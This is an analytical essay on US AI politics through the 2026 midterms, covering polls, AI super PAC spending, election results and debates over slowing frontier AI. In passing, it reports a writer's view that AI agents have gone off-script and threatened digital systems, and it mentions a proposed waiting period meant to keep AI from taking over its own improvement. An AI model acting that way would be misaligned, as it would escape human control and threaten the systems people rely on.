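Survey respondents can give their views on AI alone, while lawmakers casting a roll-call vote may have to decide on AI and tax cuts together. The earliest useful survey evidence predates the Trump campaign's turn to the tech right. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of elected county, town and city officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

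The Pew Research Center published two large surveys of the public in 2025. In the first, conducted in August 2024 with 5,410 adults, 58 percent worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In the second, conducted in June 2025 with 5,023 adults, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

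The most recent of these polls is *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) by AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
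|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
| Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |
| Pew, public, August 2024 | Regulation may not go far enough | 64% | 55% |
| Pew, public, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| AP-NORC, public, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

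In each of the surveys since 2023, at least half of Republicans took the more worried or more regulatory position. Accelerationists had strong influence over the administration's AI policy, but they had not persuaded most of the party's voters. The gap between the parties was wider in 2026 than in 2025, which might suggest that voters had begun to divide along party lines, but the survey questions differ too much to establish that. Someone can feel uneasy about AI in daily life without objecting to the pace of its development, and by September 2026 Trump had taken a side on that pace.

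People's level of concern about AI also doesn't reliably predict which rules they would accept. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 80 percent of local officials favored stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent favored rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58 percent opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. Officials from the two parties expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about the remedies, most of which had more support among Democrats. This seems to reflect the parties' older disagreement about government.

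Pew found in 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Many people were probably rating the president, so the gap is weak evidence that Republicans had become the party of regulation.

In an AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults gave high importance to human control and about half to innovation. Since those shares add up to about 130 percent, at least three in ten adults must have considered both highly important. AP-NORC didn't ask what they would give up if the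 two goals conflicted, for instance whether they would accept a six-month delay to a new model for more testing.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### The super PACs

Donors had a reason to avoid choosing a party, because whichever side won Congress would write the rules. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president,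 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

Its rival, Public First, appeared a few months later and copied the arrangement, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, ran the group, which wanted binding safety rules for the most advanced models. *The AI factions*, an online guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit (Gage, 2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

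Both networks were bipartisan by design, but the spending was less even. By late October 2026, Rouhandeh found, groups that favored the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. One smaller pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, openly tried to make regulation a partisan matter. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes an ad the group bought in Kansas, which appealed to negative polarization by warning that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The group spent only $81,000 there, and its candidate lost.

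The networks' largest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's law requiring safety plans from large AI developers. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from Federal Election Commission records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

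### The 2026 midterms

Estimates of AI super PAC spending over the whole election cycle vary by tracker. Stan gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage gives $72.3 million, using FEC filings up to November 6. Of that, the tech right spent $27.9 million and its opponents, who wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million. Transformer, the news outlet whose tracker Gage used, sorts every group as either "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide the differences between factions. The "pro-safety" label covers both Anthropic's allies, who fear catastrophe from advanced AI, and a populist group that draws on teachers' unions and objects mainly to who controls the technology.

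Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Most of the network's winning candidates ran in safe seats. Backing such candidates is a common way to build a good record, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

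Public First did better, but mainly with Democrats. The winners it backed included Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who took the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was giving up. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat in Nebraska. Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, reported the best results, since every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. They opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Their lists add up to eleven because both include Jon Husted in Ohio.

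Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats in 2026, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993, according to Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. A group that spent money against Republicans in close races would therefore have looked successful whatever its views on AI. In Florida's 25th district, the networks crossed party lines. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. One race is limited evidence, but the outcomes in Florida, South Carolina and Colorado fit the candidates' party and not which AI network backed them.

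AI may have contributed to the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, blames the war and rising costs for the Republicans' defeat. When voters name several major factors, their answers don't show which one changed their vote. A better test would compare the results of Republicans who supported AI regulation with those of similar Republicans in similar districts who didn't.

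Democratic candidates clearly thought the issue helped them. They ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, said in his victory speech, "I do not work for data centers". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes this among several similar lines.

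The local ballot measures are easier to interpret than the congressional races because people were voting directly on data centers, without a candidate's party to consider. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. High Democratic turnout may have widened the margins, but it is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The measures covered moratoriums, bans and limits on particular projects. A resident could vote for any of these because of noise or electricity bills and still be happy for AI to advance quickly elsewhere.

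## Whether party politics has made the false choice real

People who call the choice between speed and safety false point to others whose views don't fit on a single scale from slow to fast. They also claim that a government can pursue both goals together.

### The case that the choice was false

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined an older quarrel, between AI ethics researchers, who mostly work on present harms such as biased hiring software, and AI safety researchers, who worry more about losing control of future systems. They listed questions that cut across the two groups, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether it is dangerous to let anyone download a powerful model. They argued that many people hold combinations of answers that fit neither stereotype. On both the political left and right, some people took uncontrollable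 AI seriously and others dismissed it.

They also warned that belief in two camps could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Once people sort themselves into groups, fewer members of each group openly agree with the other on anything, and those members are the ones who help each group understand the other.

In an October 2024 abstract, Bristow and colleagues extended the lesson to accelerationist and cautious views of AI, where it applies less well. Ethics and safety researchers both want rules for AI companies, so they can support many of the same bills, while accelerationists generally oppose such rules. But the point about cross-cutting questions still holds.

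Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, looked for a better dividing line. Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in 2023, and she denies that the firing was a safetyist plot. She wrote that many of the safety advocates she knows are early adopters who like long-shot bets, which doesn't fit critics' description of them as anti-technology or afraid of risk. She borrowed Virginia Postrel's distinction, from the 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, a world that somebody plans and controls.

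Toner conceded that some safety proposals lean toward stasis. Her examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better, and a 2023 push to license the training of the most advanced models. But an AI that killed or disempowered people would also end dynamism, as would a company or government that used AI to hold on to power. She therefore favored measures that reduce danger without putting anyone in charge, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and a market of outside auditors. She also supported downloadable models, with some precautions before the release of the most advanced ones.

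That last exception is a real trade-off, and Toner admitted that she didn't have a full solution. "Dynamist" and "stasist" could also become another pair of labels for rival camps. But they are more useful than "accelerationist" and "decel" for judging a bill, because they focus on how a rule works, and a safety rule can be either dynamist or stasist.

Dean Ball holds views that the usual labels would separate. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and he later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan. Newsom signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it leaves out SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits.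 In October 2025, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), Ball called SB 53 not very harmful and "actually-in-many-ways-good".

Ball told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 percent or more, but thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. He took misuse seriously, and joked that being able to sue a terrorist after a pandemic was no comfort. He objected to regulation mainly because he thought early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. Someone with those beliefs could consistently reject SB 1047 and accept SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information and so leaves less to undo if lawmakers have guessed wrong.

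The policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that other accelerationists "ultimately shrugged and accepted" the SB 53 compromise, although Ball described them as still fretting about it. Both accounts can be true if they complained without trying hard to stop it. The law is good evidence that a government can require disclosure without slowing AI much. It is not evidence about stricter rules, because holding back a new model until it passes a test does delay its release. In *The Future and Its Friends* (2025), Ball called on accelerationists and safetyists to be allies, but he allowed that real trade-offs might one day make them rivals.

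### The argument that politics made it real

A person can accept all of this and still think that the choice has become real, because politics usually offers fewer options than logic does. The argument goes like this:

1. "Accelerationist" and "safetyist" now stand for opposed policy programs.
2. The leaders of the two parties have taken opposite ends.
3. Supporters follow their leaders.
4. So anyone who acts in politics must pick a side, whatever logic allows.

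The choice between speed and safety can be real in several senses. It may be impossible to have both, each side may have an organized camp with money and staff, or the sides may align with parties, so that a voter chooses one by choosing a candidate. Organized camps can form well before a clear party alignment, as they did over abortion in the 1970s. The argument that party politics has made the choice real is about camps and parties, so it could succeed even if speed and safety were perfectly compatible.

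### The slowdown calls of 2026

The argument faced a hard test in 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary (Fortune, July 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on the risks could keep up. He described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman agreed early that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction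 correct but said the details needed work.

That night David Sacks, who by then had left his role as a White House adviser but co-chaired the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

On November 30, Amodei set out his proposals for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government authority to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described this waiting period as a speed limit intended to keep AI from taking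 over its own improvement entirely.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use could not. His objection is fair for a rule that covers every model, but Amodei was writing about frontier companies. A threshold like SB 1047's $100 million in training costs would exempt nearly all the models Sacks had in mind. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Their reply strengthens Sacks's case, because it gives a reason to extend the rules to the models he wants to exempt.

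### Do the labels stand for opposed programs?

The two sides do conflict on one question. Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model, and Sacks rejected the plan that included this power. In *Failing the Future*, written around April 2026, Leicht described the accelerationists' central demand as taking "the hands off", mainly through a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in return.

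Beyond that question, it is hard to find a program on either side. Leicht thought accelerationists had kept changing their request, from a broad moratorium to narrower exemptions to a national framework, mainly to delay regulation. In *The Flood*, he found "no stable ask" on the safety side either. Some donors he knew of wanted companies to keep their best models internal, others thought public release was the only way to make models safe, and others favored nationalization.

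The executives' statements also don't match the division between the camps. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was a major donor to Leading the Future, which had campaigned against Alex Bores. On November 30, Brockman and Altman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each further step. Brockman may see no contradiction, since a person can want one national limit and dislike state laws, but he can't belong wholly to either camp.

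A skeptic would reply that companies can make statements without giving anything up. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay. Anthropic did give something up when it delayed the main training of its next model for six weeks. Other companies' support for a slowdown will be more convincing if they accept a similar delay.

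The charge of regulatory capture doesn't show which camp a critic belongs to, either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, distrusted Amodei's proposals partly because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Paris, Vance had voiced a similar suspicion of incumbents. But Karpf had also attacked the Little Tech Agenda, and he wanted AI companies to face regulation they didn't control. On a scale from accelerationist to safetyist, he would have to be placed with Sacks on Amodei's motives and with Amodei on the need for law.

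### Have the party leaders taken opposite ends?

Trump came closest to making the false choice real on September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But he also said, "We can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a continued lead over China. Amodei shared Johnson's concern about keeping the lead, and argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China's allowed.

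The administration's actions were also more mixed than its rhetoric. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately thought a completely hands-off approach would not work. They had already improvised regulation twice that summer because they feared cyberattacks, first over new models from Anthropic and then over new models from OpenAI. The voluntary White House accord followed in September.

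Leading Democrats had not united behind the opposite extreme. Barack Obama advised his party to campaign on AI, with plans to address safety, effects on children and job losses. His position was far more moderate than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a milder one.

The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argued that AI divides both party coalitions. His map of politicians, donors and advocates in May 2026 has four groups:

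| | Skeptical of AI | Favorable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Sanders, Elizabeth Warren | Newsom, Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon | Vance, Sacks, Andreessen |

Saunders found that the skeptics in the two parties attack technology companies in similar terms but propose different remedies. A few of his placements are debatable. He put Garry Tan with the Republicans, although Tan's stated party was the Democrats. He also counted Bores as favorable to AI, yet Leading the Future made Bores its main target because of his safety law. A politician can evidently favor AI without favoring light regulation.

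Evidence from abroad partly supports the view that AI is becoming a left-right issue. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what parties said about AI and work. Mainstream and radical right parties mostly wanted to promote AI. Radical left parties mostly wanted to regulate or restrict it, while social democrats fell in between but leaned toward adoption. The study covered only what parties said about AI and work, so it can't show how they divide over catastrophic risk.

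Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties, after allowing for ideology and country. If the same is true in the United States, some of the Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI comes from holding the White House and may fade when they lose it. The two parties' leaders differ in emphasis, with Trump's side much more worried about losing to China, but they are far from dividing into one party for speed and another for safety.

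### Do supporters follow?

Political scientists disagree about how voters come to share their party's positions. Saunders contrasted two accounts. In the standard one, by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, party leaders took clear positions on race after 1964 and voters adopted them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz have argued since the 1990s that much of the change came from voters moving to the party that already matched their beliefs as the leaders' differences became clearer.

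The accounts make different predictions about AI. If leaders shape opinion, Republican voters should gradually adopt Trump's view. If voters choose parties by what they already believe, those who distrust AI will look for candidates who share their distrust, and Republican politicians will have a reason to put such candidates forward. In September 2026 a majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. That fits the voter-led account better, but little time has passed, and sorting over race took decades. Saunders also noted that voters rank AI well below issues such as inflation and immigration, so many may hardly have noticed what their leaders think about it. He meant his map to describe political elites, not the electorate.

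The pressure to conform is easier to see among conservative writers. *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026), published late that September, described a "developing right-wing consensus" that AI doomerism is foolish or worse. Its author, Andrew Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, disagreed with that consensus because he thought recent incidents had shown that AI agents could go off-script and threaten digital systems. He made what he called an "embarrassing confession" that he agreed with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, and his embarrassment is a small example of negative polarization. But he published the article anyway, in a magazine whose executive director disagreed with him and whose other senior editor agreed.

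Ball even thought that people who fear AI catastrophe fit in better on the right, because he thought many progressive critics dislike technology companies too much to believe those companies are about to build anything momentous. Democrats attacked the companies in the midterm campaigns, but this doesn't refute him, since voters can resent data centers without expecting superintelligence.

### Must everyone pick a side?

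Ball warned in October 2025 that AI policy seemed to be "negatively polarizing" along accelerationist and safetyist lines. Shortly before, he had suggested that this polarization made productive compromise impossible. He was describing commentators and policy specialists, a much smaller group than either party. The super PACs brought the dispute into elections. Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that a fight between two super PAC networks "condenses what is fundamentally not a single issue into a binary for-or-against". A moderate member of Congress could side fully with the accelerationists and attract attack ads, side fully with the populists, or say nothing.

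Many politicians preferred to say nothing. After both networks had spent heavily on the Manhattan primary that Bores lost, Leicht reported in *The Flood* that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI. Politicians can avoid picking a side by staying silent, so the argument's conclusion is too strong as it stands, though those who do so lose most of their influence over the law.

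Attempts to combine the two programs met opposition. In mid-2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced models into federal law and strengthened the government's testing center, in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Leicht and Ball had both urged a similar trade the previous autumn. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because it would override state laws. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht found that the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions.

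The safety groups had a reason for what they did, because their allies against the moratorium, including labor unions and child-safety campaigners, had helped produce the 99 to 1 Senate vote and had little to gain from a deal about advanced models. Leicht acknowledged this and thought the bill would probably have failed anyway. The episode is still the best evidence for the argument, because it involves people who found a position between the camps and suffered for it.

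Leicht doubted that either camp would benefit for long. He expected voters to care more about jobs and children than about advanced models, and populists in both parties to push accelerationists and safetyists aside. He was wrong to think in 2025 that safety donors could not match Leading the Future's money, because groups that wanted more regulation outspent the tech right in the midterms. The populist groups' good results fit his broader prediction, although the Democratic wave probably explains much of their success. If he is right, a candidate in 2028 will face at least three camps, and the choice between speed and safety will describe only part of the contest.

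The pressure to choose a side also depends on what a politician is trying to do. In a primary, taking a side can bring in millions of dollars. But a Democrat who wants a federal law with binding rules for advanced AI before Trump leaves office in January 2029 will need either his signature or the many Republican votes required to override his veto.
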